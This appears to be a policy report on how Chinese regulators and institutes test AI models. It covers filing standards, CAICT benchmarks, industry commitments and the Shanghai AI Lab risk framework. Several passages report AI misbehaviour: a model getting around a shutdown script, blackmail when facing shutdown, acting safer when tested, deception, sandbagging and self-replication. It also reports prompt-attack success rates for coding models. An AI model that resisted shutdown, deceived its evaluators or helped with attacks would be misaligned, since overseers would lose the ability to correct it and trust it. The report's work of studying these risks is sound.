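Companies base the security assessment on GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and succeeded TC260-003, a technical document by TC260 titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The "T" marks a recommended standard, which companies may in principle ignore. But the standard's introduction lists filing and registration among its purposes, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get a filing number. CNCERT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it, as did several companies that have to file their own models, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek.

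The standard sorts 31 risks into five groups. For each risk, a company must write a minimum number of test questions, 50 in the first two groups and 20 in the others. Multiplying these out shows where the drafters' priorities lay:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 400 |
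| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 140 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three quarters of them in the first two groups. The bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, so the company chooses the topics of the other 870. The bank must cover every language the service supports and every type of output, such as text or video, and the company must update the questions at least monthly.

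To test the model, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the answers by hand. They also check at least 1,000 with keywords or classification models, which are programs trained to recognise forbidden content. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's output before any filtering, so users of the finished service should see far fewer bad answers than the one in ten it allows.

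A separate test covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, and assessors try at least 300 of each. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by training the model to refuse anything that mentions politics. The model has to discuss sensitive subjects in an acceptable way.

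The rules on training data are similar. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the company must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which here means containing any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. It checks again after collection, then filters everything it has kept. At least 96% of a hand-checked sample of 4,000 items must be clean. An automated check must also cover at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of the data checked must be clean. Companies may use foreign data, but they must combine it "reasonably" with Chinese data, and the standard does not specify a ratio.

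Some of the remaining rules concern a model's technical security. Developers must regularly look for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and audit the software they used to build it. They must also monitor users' inputs for attacks. If a company misses any expected result in the section it is assessing, apart from a few optional items, the result for that section is "non-compliant".

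A fairly obvious weakness of the assessment is that the company writes its own test questions. The standard recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it does not require the company to keep the training questions separate from those in the final assessment. A developer that used the same questions for both would get a high score that revealed little about how the model handles unfamiliar ones. The tests run by officials guard against this if the officials use their own questions. CSET also cautions, in the introduction to its translation of the standard, that the stricter requirements may be hard to enforce when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new versions so quickly.

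### What a sample of 1,000 misses

Suppose that a model fails in some seriously harmful way once in every 10,000 uses, and that assessors give it 1,000 prompts typical of ordinary use. For each prompt, the chance of not seeing the failure is 0.9999. The chance of not seeing it in any of them is

0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905

so the assessors miss the failure about 90% of the time. If they used 2,000 prompts, they would still miss it about 82% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they would need about 30,000. Meanwhile, a popular service that answered ten million prompts a day would produce the failure about a thousand times daily.

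Even if the failure appeared among the 1,000 answers, the model could still pass, because the 90% mark allows a hundred bad answers and a mildly sexist joke counts the same as instructions that could kill somebody. A company might well fix the failure after seeing it, but the pass mark doesn't require it to.

The sample is much better at detecting common failures. A model that gives bad answers to 8% of the questions would pass about 99% of the time, while one that gives bad answers to 12% would pass only about 3% of the time. A pass is decent evidence that a model rarely produces the listed kinds of content when asked the company's questions. It is weak evidence about rare failures and hardly any evidence about dangers not on the list.

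Unlike this calculation, real assessments use questions meant to provoke bad answers, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary uses might appear much more often in the test. But this only helps if the questions cover the right subject. If none of them concern computer viruses, asking 30,000 won't reveal whether the model can write one.

### What filing leaves out

The national standard does not require companies to report how much computing power (compute) they used for training. Compute is a rough guide to how capable a model is likely to be, so a regulator could use it to pick out the few filings that deserve close attention. The older TC260-003 came slightly closer by requiring a supply-chain security assessment of the hardware and software beneath a model, which would have involved the chips. The national standard has no such clause, and Guangzhou's guide does not list compute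 among its filing materials either.

The filing form that provincial offices give to companies could still include a question about training compute. A Peking University form for registering campus AI projects, dated May 2026, has fields for the number and maker of the training chips, the location and ownership of any outside cloud provider, and the amount of training data. The university may have modelled these fields on the official form, or it may have wanted the information for itself. The answers would not be enough to calculate total compute, which also depends on how long the chips ran and how efficiently the developer used them.

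Dangerous capabilities are a clearer omission. The standard doesn't require companies to test whether a model can break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon, deceive its evaluators or copy itself to another machine. An official could perhaps treat some answers on these subjects as promoting terrorism or endangering national security, or use the catch-all entry for other illegal content. But the tests only record how a model answers particular questions, not what it could do with better prompting, tools and several hours to work on a problem. Filing therefore covers few of the newer dangers in version 3.0 of the Framework. If the government receives results on dangerous capabilities, it gets them in other ways, such as through CAICT's voluntary tests.

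Developers do not have to file a model that they use only internally. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption makes research easier, and it is reasonable for a hospital that tries out a small model on its own records. It also covers a leading laboratory that uses its most powerful model yet to write code for the next one. If AI is speeding up its own development, as TC260 now believes, the signs would probably appear first in models used this way. The CAC might not learn of such a model until months later, if the developer decided to release it.

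The exemption also seems to cover companies that offer a model only abroad. Services for business customers are a grey area. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials sometimes interpreted "public-facing" broadly enough to include them, but consumer products still faced much higher hurdles. Bit Wise thought some companies might therefore focus on business customers, or launch overseas while waiting for approval at home.

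Open-weight models fall partly outside the system. The rules apply to services that generate content for the public, and the national standard defines a provider as somebody who offers such a service through a chat window, a programming interface or something similar. A developer that only uploads a file of trained parameters does not clearly meet this definition, although a regulator has some room to argue that it does. The largest Chinese developers usually run a public chatbot or programming interface as well, so the CAC should eventually see some version of their open models, though not the copies that people run in private. A provider that installs a model on phones must equip it with a regularly updated keyword filter and safety logs that the phone can upload or export, but a person who runs downloaded weights on a home computer does not need either.

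Another weakness is that many filings probably describe a model that the public no longer uses. After an important update, the provider must organise a new assessment in-house and keep a record of it, but the standard does not define "important" or require the provider to send the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to the details of only one of the 1,245 filed services, though providers must have updated far more of them. Some updates may have led to a new filing, and the CAC may have heard about others informally.

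### The case for filing as leverage

Filing could still be useful to the state even if the paperwork covers the wrong things. Before a model reaches the public, officials can try it, ask for changes and refuse a filing number until they are satisfied. Few governments can do this routinely for the products of every major domestic developer. Bit Wise argued in 2024 that, if filing worked as a licensing system, it could become a powerful tool for governing frontier risks.

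Experts disagreed at the time about whether filing worked like a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese technology regulation, cited lawyers who had noticed that many companies only had to register their security assessments with a local CAC office. Sheehan thought that regulators were treating registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they felt comfortable with a model. The evidence favours Sheehan on large public chatbots. Bit Wise's interviewees described several rounds of testing and retraining, which step 5 of Guangzhou's procedure allows for. Zhang's description fits the lighter route better, and most companies that build on somebody else's model would experience the process that way.

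Bit Wise found signs that the CAC stays in contact with AI companies after a model launches, much as it does with social media platforms. In an emergency, this contact might matter more than anything in the original filing. If a model started to behave dangerously, officials would already know whom to call, and the company would have a strong reason to answer because it would need the CAC's approval for its next product.

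However, a lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering thorough reviews for high-risk models only. Filings have since risen from an average of about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 in 2026. Covington noted that the 2023 measures did not define a high-risk category, so a frontier model and a simple writing assistant go through essentially the same procedure. Faster processing is welcome to companies, but it suggests that officials are under pressure to approve models quickly. The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised in August 2024 to streamline filing and reduce its cost to businesses.

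Expertise is also a problem. The lawyers agreed that content was the CAC's main concern in testing, and its staff have long experience of judging whether a text is politically acceptable. Judging whether a model could help somebody attack a power grid takes different skills, and Sheehan and Singer thought China was behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks. The CAC could borrow specialists from the institutes, but it would first have to decide that a filing needed them, and companies do not have to give it the information to make that decision.

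The CAC could probably fix part of this without new legislation. It introduced the second filing procedure before any regulation described it, so it could presumably ask the dozen or so most advanced developers for their training compute and the results of their dangerous-capability tests. Models kept inside a company would be harder to cover, because Article 2 excludes them from the measures and the CAC would probably need the other six agencies to agree to a change.

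## How CAICT tests and reports on AI models

CAICT, a think tank under MIIT, collects some of the information that companies don't have to file with the CAC. For example, it has measured how readily coding models help with cyberattacks. But companies usually take part in its evaluations voluntarily, and only some of the results are public.

### The 2026 round, from call to certificate

Early in 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for that year's safety evaluations. It planned to test their models and products in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translated Chinese writing about AI. Entering a CAICT evaluation takes little effort. For a separate 2026 evaluation of AI platforms for marketing and customer service, CAICT asked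 companies to scan a QR code and fill in an online form by 30 June.

Ding picked out one test from each of the safety round's five categories: the safety of coding models, the trustworthiness of platforms for developing models, the security of AI smartphones, the use of agents to automate security work, and the "autonomy rate" of AI coding. Some check whether AI is safe and others check how useful it is for security. CAICT can put them in one round because *anquan* covers both. The coding autonomy test might be the most relevant to frontier risk. If it measures how much programming AI does without human help, it is close to an indicator of the self-acceleration that TC260 described in version 3.0 of the Framework, though CAICT may only want to measure productivity.

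The first results of CAICT's agent evaluations appeared on 8 July at a forum it ran with the Internet Society of China. The AI company Unisound announced that its office agent, Shouya Claw, had passed CAICT's first safety evaluation of "Claw-type" agents for businesses, a name that apparently comes from OpenClaw. Unisound's notice, which 千龙网 reprinted as *中国信通院首批智能体评估成果发布，云知声三项成果入选* (2026), mentions a controlled sandbox and a complete audit trail but gives no score, description of the tests or figure for how many products entered or failed. At the same forum, Unisound had a document-checking application added to a register of trusted agents and joined an open-source community that CAICT had helped to launch, so CAICT was recruiting as a partner a company it was also evaluating. Unisound did not say whether the agent evaluation was part of the round announced earlier in the year, but the subject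 and dates fit.

Nine days later, 东方财富网's *“云智手机”获中国信通院智能体安全能力L5级认证* (2026) reported that a phone agent from a China Telecom subsidiary had been certified at level L5 in CAICT's assessment of agent safety and had completed registration in Shanghai. Registration doesn't require a security assessment report, so CAICT's certificate may be the main outside check on how safely this agent operates a phone.

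It is unclear what L5 means here, but it may refer to the scale in a guide that CAICT and Xinhua's website had published on 10 June. The guide grades assistant agents from L1, for those that meet basic compliance requirements, to L5, for those that have several layers of defence, keep traceable records and can withstand advanced, persistent attackers. Assessors review documents, check settings and try to break in. If the phone agent's certificate uses this scale, a consumer product received the top grade within about five weeks of the guide's release, which seems remarkably quick.

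According to Xinhuanet's (新华网) own report, the guide also recommends giving agents an authoritative knowledge base to keep their answers accurate and in line with approved values, and presents Xinhua's material as a suitable source. This may well reduce factual errors, but one of the guide's publishers could profit from the advice.

In late October CAICT released the first results of another evaluation, for agents that find software vulnerabilities. Tulongfeng, a system built by the cybersecurity company 360, was the first in China to pass, according to 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026). The evaluation has 12 requirements covering the variety of targets, the complexity of the tasks, the degree of automation and the accuracy of the findings. A pass shows that the system is good at finding weaknesses, which is useful to defenders and would be equally useful to attackers. The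 detailed scores would give officials who monitor frontier risk much better evidence of what Chinese agents can do in cyberspace than the announcement of a pass does.

These evaluations also have a selection problem. A company that expects to fail can choose not to take part, and one that fails has no reason to publicize it. The certificates identify some products that met CAICT's requirements, but they can't show how common unsafe products are.

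### From the first benchmark to hallucination scores

CAICT published the first results of its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. *First results from CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark* (Ding, 2024) notes that CAICT wanted the benchmark to become authoritative. The early tests checked how well models resisted adversarial attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material that a model reads. They also covered "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", so CAICT was testing for something like loss of control two years before agents became the government's main worry.

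*人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a CAICT report on AI safety governance published in January, says that more than 30 organisations helped to launch the benchmark through the institute's industry alliance. The benchmark had over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods. The items covered over 30 types of risk under three headings: legal and political red lines, data security, and social ethics. Version 2.0 has five headings instead: content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier issues.

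However, the published results became narrower for a while. A May 2025 update covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to invent facts or contradict the material it is given. Ding relayed scores for fifteen models in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, and all of them hallucinated more than 10% of the time. CAICT also reports rates above 10% for language models, and above 30% for models that also handle images and other media. These error rates are serious for a hospital or a bank, but they are little evidence of whether a model could escape human control.

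Ding first concluded that the benchmark had shrunk, but withdrew the criticism after finding that CAICT had also been running detailed tests on coding models. Ding, a specialist who had followed the benchmark from the start, had missed one of its most important results, which suggests that CAICT publishes them in ways that make them hard to find. Ding still considered it the best of three Chinese safety benchmarks for regular updates.

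CAICT's other results are scattered and come with little context. CAICT reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content 200% more often when testers tried to provoke it. That means the rate tripled, but how serious this is depends on whether it rose from, say, 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. CAICT did not name the model. A joint test by CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found sensitive material in 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1. CAICT called this a new type of content risk, presumably because a model's reasoning can be unacceptable even when its final answer is acceptable.

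The same research report, from November 2025, also describes a fault in R1 that researchers at Peking University discovered. A harmless prompt, "The distance between two paths in a tree", could make the model reason without stopping. Random characters sometimes had the same effect. An attacker could use such prompts to waste a company's computing power without asking for any forbidden content, so a test that only checks for bad answers would miss the problem.

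### The coding-model tests of 2025

CAICT's most useful published evidence on frontier risk comes from its tests of coding models. In July 2025 it rated 15 models from three Chinese companies: nine Qwen models from Alibaba, four GLM models from Zhipu (now called Z.AI) and two models from DeepSeek. CAICT published the full results in November, together with a 58-page report on AI safety.

To build the test set, CAICT took pieces of code from real open-source projects and turned them into risky samples. It then used known methods of prompt attack to write malicious instructions. As CAICT described it in January 2026, the set contains more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages, with 14 basic functions and 13 methods of attack. The evaluation also looked for ordinary malfunctions, such as faulty code. AI Safety in China reports the main findings:

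| Task | Finding |
|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
| Resisting advanced prompt attacks | Models refused less than 40% of the time |
| Rewriting existing code | Models resisted malicious requests 53.7% of the time |
| Explaining code | Models made errors, but CAICT saw less potential for misuse |

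CAICT rated the risk of one model as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. It warned that coding models could enable large cyberattacks without a human operator. The newsletter itself concluded that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against this kind of misuse.

A success rate of 32.7% may sound fairly low, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of getting working attack code at least once in five attempts would be

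1 − 0.673^5 ≈ 0.86

or 86%. Ten attempts would give about a 63% chance of getting code that was ready to use, assuming that the 9.5% is a share of all outputs. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, and some of the 15 models must have been much safer than others. Still, a safeguard that fails a third of the time won't stop a patient person.

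The filing standard, by comparison, requires a model to refuse 95% of the questions it should not answer. A model could pass that test and still do badly on CAICT's, because the company writes the filing questions itself and doesn't have to disguise them with the 13 attack methods CAICT uses.

The coding results don't show how much damage the models could cause in practice. An attacker with working code still needs a suitable target and a way in, and might have found similar code online. The models were also open-source, so a determined user could retrain them to remove any safeguards. The figures describe models from mid-2025, which more capable ones have since replaced.

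CAICT anonymised most of the detailed results. Readers know that two of the 15 models were high-risk and which three companies took part, but a software firm choosing between the models could not use the ratings to avoid those two. CAICT has a practical reason to be discreet, because it depends on the same companies to register for its evaluations and sign its safety commitments. The public therefore learns which products pass and how many models do badly, but rarely which ones do badly. MIIT can presumably get the full list if it asks.

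CAICT didn't strictly need the companies' permission to test open-source models, since anybody can download them. That may be why these results are much less flattering than the certificates. It would need permission to test a model that a developer keeps private.

### Why loss of control ranked fairly low

The report that accompanied the full coding results, published on 24 November 2025, also covers two "frontier risks" that CAICT has hardly tested: "alignment resistance", presumably a model's resistance to attempts to shape its behaviour, and AI that becomes self-aware. As evidence of self-awareness, CAICT cited a case in which AI agents talked to each other in a non-human language. This is weak evidence, because people routinely design computers to exchange data in such languages.

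CAICT then proposed a way to decide which risks officials should deal with first. Its matrix has three variables, which are the severity of the harm, the likelihood that it will occur and the maturity of the technology. AI Safety in China summarises the result:

| Priority | Severity, likelihood and maturity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe and likely; already present in current systems | None given |
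| Medium | Fairly low severity, but likely and based on mature technology | Chatbots that leak data in certain industries |
| Medium-low | Very severe, but unlikely in the near term and based on immature technology | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
| Low | Limited in scope, or not yet a threat to the physical world | New applications that are still being tried out |

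CAICT considered it possible that humans might lose control of AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It ranked this risk below chatbot leaks because it thought AGI was some way off, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation in the meantime.

The matrix is a defensible guide to what officials should do next month, because a regulator can order a company to fix a leaking chatbot today, whereas nobody has a proven method of controlling a system much more intelligent than its makers. But it is a poor guide to which risks matter most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data leak would cause 10 units of harm and has a 90% chance of happening within a year, while loss of control would cause a million units and has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The expected harm is then 9 units for the leak and 1,000 for loss of control, so an unlikely risk can deserve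 far more attention than a likely one if it is severe enough.

The third variable, maturity, makes the problem worse. Immature technology is the main reason for thinking that loss of control is unlikely in the near term, so marking the risk down for both likelihood and maturity partly counts that immaturity twice. Starting early also makes sense for a risk that could take years to prepare for.

In January, two months later, CAICT published a report with evidence that complicates the ranking. It describes an experiment by the American research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 model got around a shutdown script in 7 of 100 tests, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. In another experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time when it faced an imminent shutdown. CAICT also cited research in which large reasoning models behaved more safely when they were being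 tested. These results suggest that some elements of loss of control were already present in existing models, though they don't directly contradict the November matrix because none of these systems was an AGI.

CAICT took these findings from other researchers and presented none from its own benchmark. It described ways to detect a deceptive model, including monitoring its written reasoning and setting traps disguised as ordinary tasks, but credited them to Anthropic, OpenAI and other foreign groups and introduced the subject as something to "explore". CAICT admitted that methods for identifying and testing AI risks were generally seriously inadequate. It had observed in November that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions.

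The ranking may have changed since. TC260 later stated that AI is already speeding up its own progress. Anyone at CAICT who accepts this would have to raise the likelihood score in the matrix, and probably the maturity score too.

### A warning about weapons that the report left out

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, CAICT head Yu Xiaohui called rapid AI progress a double-edged sword. Yu warned that people might misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. But CAICT's long safety report four months later did not discuss these weapons, which AI Safety in China found surprising.

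The January report may explain why CAICT did not rank the risk of biological and chemical weapons. In a passage on the difficulties companies face in assessing their systems, CAICT wrote that it is hard to calculate the probability that somebody will use AI to make such weapons. A matrix based on likelihood is of little use for a risk whose likelihood nobody can estimate. But the likelihood of loss of control is also hard to estimate, and CAICT did rank that risk. Perhaps its staff know more about software than about biology, or prefer not to publish their views on weapons.

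The audience may also have mattered. Yu was speaking at a session on AI safety with prominent foreign scientists, where weapons of mass destruction are a natural subject. CAICT's reports are mainly for Chinese companies and officials, who deal with data leaks and false answers every day. Although the speech is good evidence that the head of CAICT takes the danger seriously, it does little to show that anyone there tests for it, and none of the results described above cover it.

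### The industry's safety commitments

CAICT also tries to get information from developers by asking them to describe their own precautions. The seventeen companies that signed its alliance's AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, among them Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, made six promises:

- set up a safety team and manage risks
- test the safety of their models
- protect data
- secure their infrastructure
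- be more open about their models
- advance research on frontier safety

The alliance modelled the promises closely on those that developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year, according to AI Frontiers. In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of how companies were carrying out the promises.

A revised version followed at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. The sixth promise now included preventing risks in "frontier fields" and better assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. CAICT did not define these risks, and it dropped the original references to agents and robots. A new seventh promise covered international dialogue. The preamble calls self-discipline a foundation for winning international trust. The text appeared under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which credits CAICT with leading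 the initiative.

Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin also joined, bringing the total to 22. These five companies are better known for phones, network equipment and cybersecurity than for frontier models. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek did not join the second round. CAICT still counted the original 17 companies among its signatories, so DeepSeek had not necessarily withdrawn from the first version. For monitoring frontier AI, DeepSeek's absence from the revised commitments probably matters more than the addition of five companies with less advanced models.

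The commitments don't legally require companies to disclose anything, but signatories are supposed to describe things such as their safety team's structure, risk management plans, minimum safety requirements, red-teaming methods (how they attack their own models to find weaknesses) and emergency procedures. By July 2025, 18 companies had done so, and CAICT's website listed 43 of their practices. If all 18 were signatories, four of the 22 signatories had disclosed nothing. Concordia AI found the summaries rather generic, with little detail about what individual companies do. For instance, a statement that a company red-teams its models is of limited use without the number of testers, the attacks they tried and what they found.

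Public evidence of compliance is therefore limited. In its January report, CAICT suggested that future tests in sandboxes and with outside partners could help ensure that companies' disclosures were true, which implies that it was not yet checking them systematically. AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that compliance with the separate but similar Seoul promises was patchy around the world, and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

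China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explained in an interview that ChinAI summarised in 2026. The state relies mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems promptly. CAICT's voluntary commitments could be a useful supplement if companies published their test results, but so far companies have mostly described their procedures.

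### Why one ministry needs two benchmarks

In July 2026, MIIT's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre began recruiting partners for another safety benchmark. It argued that existing frameworks could not meet the complex needs of safety governance. The industry needed a standardised platform to help with compliance, according to Chen. The notice appeared on a Monday and applications were apparently due the next day, so the centre may already have had some partners in mind.

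The planned benchmark will cover six dimensions, ranging from content safety to trustworthiness. It will use fuzzing, in which a program sends a system many strange or malformed inputs to see what goes wrong. Stress tests and human reviewers will supplement the fuzzing. The aim is to reduce hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

The centre seems to be building a practical tool for companies that have to meet the filing standard, which may be why MIIT wants a second benchmark. The best clue is the word "compliance", and the benchmark's 31 risks, in five categories, probably come from that standard. CAICT's work is broader, ranging from hallucination tests and studies of coding models to certificates for phone agents, and much of it has no direct connection to filing. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot will satisfy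 the CAC could reasonably find the new benchmark more useful.

Rivalry is another possible explanation. Testing brings an institute influence, industry contacts and perhaps income, and the centre has little reason to leave all this to CAICT. CNCERT also announced its own initiative on AI cybersecurity testing on 18 May 2026, with guidance from the CAC and other agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026). An AI company could soon have several sets of state-backed tests to choose from, and would prefer to advertise the one on which it does best.

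CAICT had complained in January that the industry had no agreed safety benchmark and that results from different institutions were hard to compare because their methods, data and measures differed. Another benchmark will make this problem worse unless MIIT gets its two institutes to coordinate. If they tested some of the same models and published the scores side by side, a large disagreement would reveal a weak test or a model that had learned to do well on only one of them. Neither institute has announced plans to do this.

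The new benchmark's six dimensions also don't include a separate category for biological weapons, autonomous cyberattack or escape from human control, all dangers that CAICT has neglected. A test for jailbreaks might show that a model will discuss a dangerous subject, but not whether its help would make an attack succeed.

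## Tests for catastrophic risk at state-backed laboratories

Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) test for several dangers that CAICT mostly does not, including biological weapons, AI that copies itself and AI that resists human control. They test both Chinese and foreign models, and they name the models. Neither is a regulator, so developers can ignore their results.

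### How the Shanghai framework grades a model

The Shanghai laboratory uses the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a method it wrote with Concordia AI. (TC260's Framework is a separate document.) The laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 in July 2025, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) dates version 1.5 to February 2026. Version 2.0 was in use by November. The laboratory's web page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts dangers by origin. Misuse comes from malicious people, and loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine oversight. Accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgement, and systemic risks come from institutions that don't fit the technology.

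Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) breaks each danger into three parts. The deployment environment is the setting in which the model works, including its tools and the controls on it. The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause the harm, and the enabling capability is the skill that makes the harm possible. TC260's grading system also considers the setting and the level of intelligence, but it has no separate category for who might misuse the system.

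This analysis leads to two kinds of boundary. A red line is an outcome the laboratory considers intolerable. A yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to such an outcome, so crossing it is an early warning. A model that has crossed neither is in the green zone and suits routine deployment with continuous monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The developer of a model in the red zone should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

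One example is the cyberattack testing of DeepSeek-R1-0528, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. One of the laboratory's two cyber tests is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a practice server and find a hidden piece of text.

1. **Environment.** The agent works from an isolated computer with standard security tools and full internet access. The wider analysis also considers harsher settings, such as criminal networks and secret state operations.
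2. **Threat source.** The laboratory imagines a person with some knowledge of hacking who uses the agent to exploit known weaknesses faster.
3. **Capability.** The agent needs both security knowledge and general skill. The largest of the four knowledge tests has 44,823 multiple-choice questions, and the general tests cover coding, reasoning, mathematics and the use of tools.
4. **Zone.** No model in the July 2025 round crossed the yellow line for cyberattack, so R1 was in the green zone for this risk.

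To compare models whose tests use different scales, the laboratory converts every score to a number between 0 and 1:

(model's score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

R1 scored 50.3 on GAIA, a test of practical tasks for AI assistants. Scores ranged from 4.9 to 61.2, so R1's normalised score is (50.3 − 4.9) / (61.2 − 4.9) ≈ 0.81. Its average normalised score across the eleven general benchmarks is about 0.89, second only to OpenAI's o4-mini at 0.97. R1 was therefore a good model to test for anyone worried about what Chinese models could do.

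This score is useful for ranking models but would make a poor threshold, because it depends on which other models the laboratory tests. If a new model scored 100 on GAIA, R1's converted score would drop from 0.81 to 0.48 even though R1 hadn't changed. A fixed boundary such as the yellow line avoids this problem, provided assessors define the threat scenario precisely enough to recognise the scenario when it occurs.

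### Why open weights need stricter zones

R1 also reveals a difficulty with the yellow zone. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, so it couldn't have introduced controlled deployment afterwards if the result had been worse. Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI dealt with this in a companion document. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, keep the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 but change what the zones mean for a release:

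| Zone | Models in general | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with monitoring | Publish the weights with documentation and watch for harm |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Release in stages, or restrict access to vetted users |
| Red | Suspend development or deployment | Suspend or postpone release; if the weights are already out, rely on defences elsewhere |

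They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and that assessors should judge it by what a well-resourced group could get out of it after further training. Ordinary users can use that group's work too, since one team can strip out the safeguards and share the modified model with everyone.

Tse and colleagues add a fourth dimension, societal resilience, which includes strong cyber defences and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A release crosses the threshold when the other three dimensions exceed what society can absorb. This is sensible in principle, because a flaw that everyone has already patched is of little use to a hacker. But they recommend a holistic judgement instead of a test for each dimension, and a company that is keen to publish a model could easily convince itself that society is resilient enough.

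The document deliberately leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release makes it worse. This reasoning seems hasty, because Tse and colleagues themselves stress that nobody can recall published weights, and recalling or shutting down a model is one of the more obvious responses if it starts to evade human control.

### The July 2025 results

The laboratory tested 18 models in its first round, eight of them Chinese. DeepSeek made two and Alibaba six. Of the ten foreign models, Meta had made four, OpenAI and Anthropic two each, and Google and the French company Mistral one each. All five closed models were American. The laboratory examined seven areas of risk, and five of these also feature in an update from February 2026 by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*:

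| Area | What the laboratory measured | Zones, July 2025 | Update, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Hacking exercises and autonomous attacks | All green | Models solve easy and medium exercises but fail those that need long planning |
| Biological and chemical | Hazardous knowledge, refusals and correction of laboratory protocols | Most might be yellow | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifts in the opinions of people and other models | Most yellow | Newer reasoning models are much more persuasive |
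| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberate underperformance | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | A little bad training data can spread dishonesty |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Pretending to share the developer's goal | All green | Agents pick up unsafe habits from their memories and tools |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to another machine | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | A new scenario with the threat of termination |
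| Collusion | Fraud by groups of agents | No zone | No update |

Shanghai AI Lab reported no results in the red zone, but it found that safety scores for cyberattack, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newer models. It did not assign collusion a zone because the danger depends on the society around the agents as well as on the model.

The most serious result was for biological and chemical risks, where the laboratory couldn't rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone and said it needed more detailed threat modelling to go further. This caution was responsible, and later evidence supports it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that models outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work. If that is right, the strongest models seem to warrant at least a yellow rating, and they would still need good safeguards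 to stay out of the red zone.

The green rating for uncontrolled AI research is less reassuring than it sounds. The main test examined whether a model would secretly pursue another goal while appearing to pursue its developer's. It did not measure how much of a developer's research AI can do, and a model could greatly speed up AI development without deceiving anyone.

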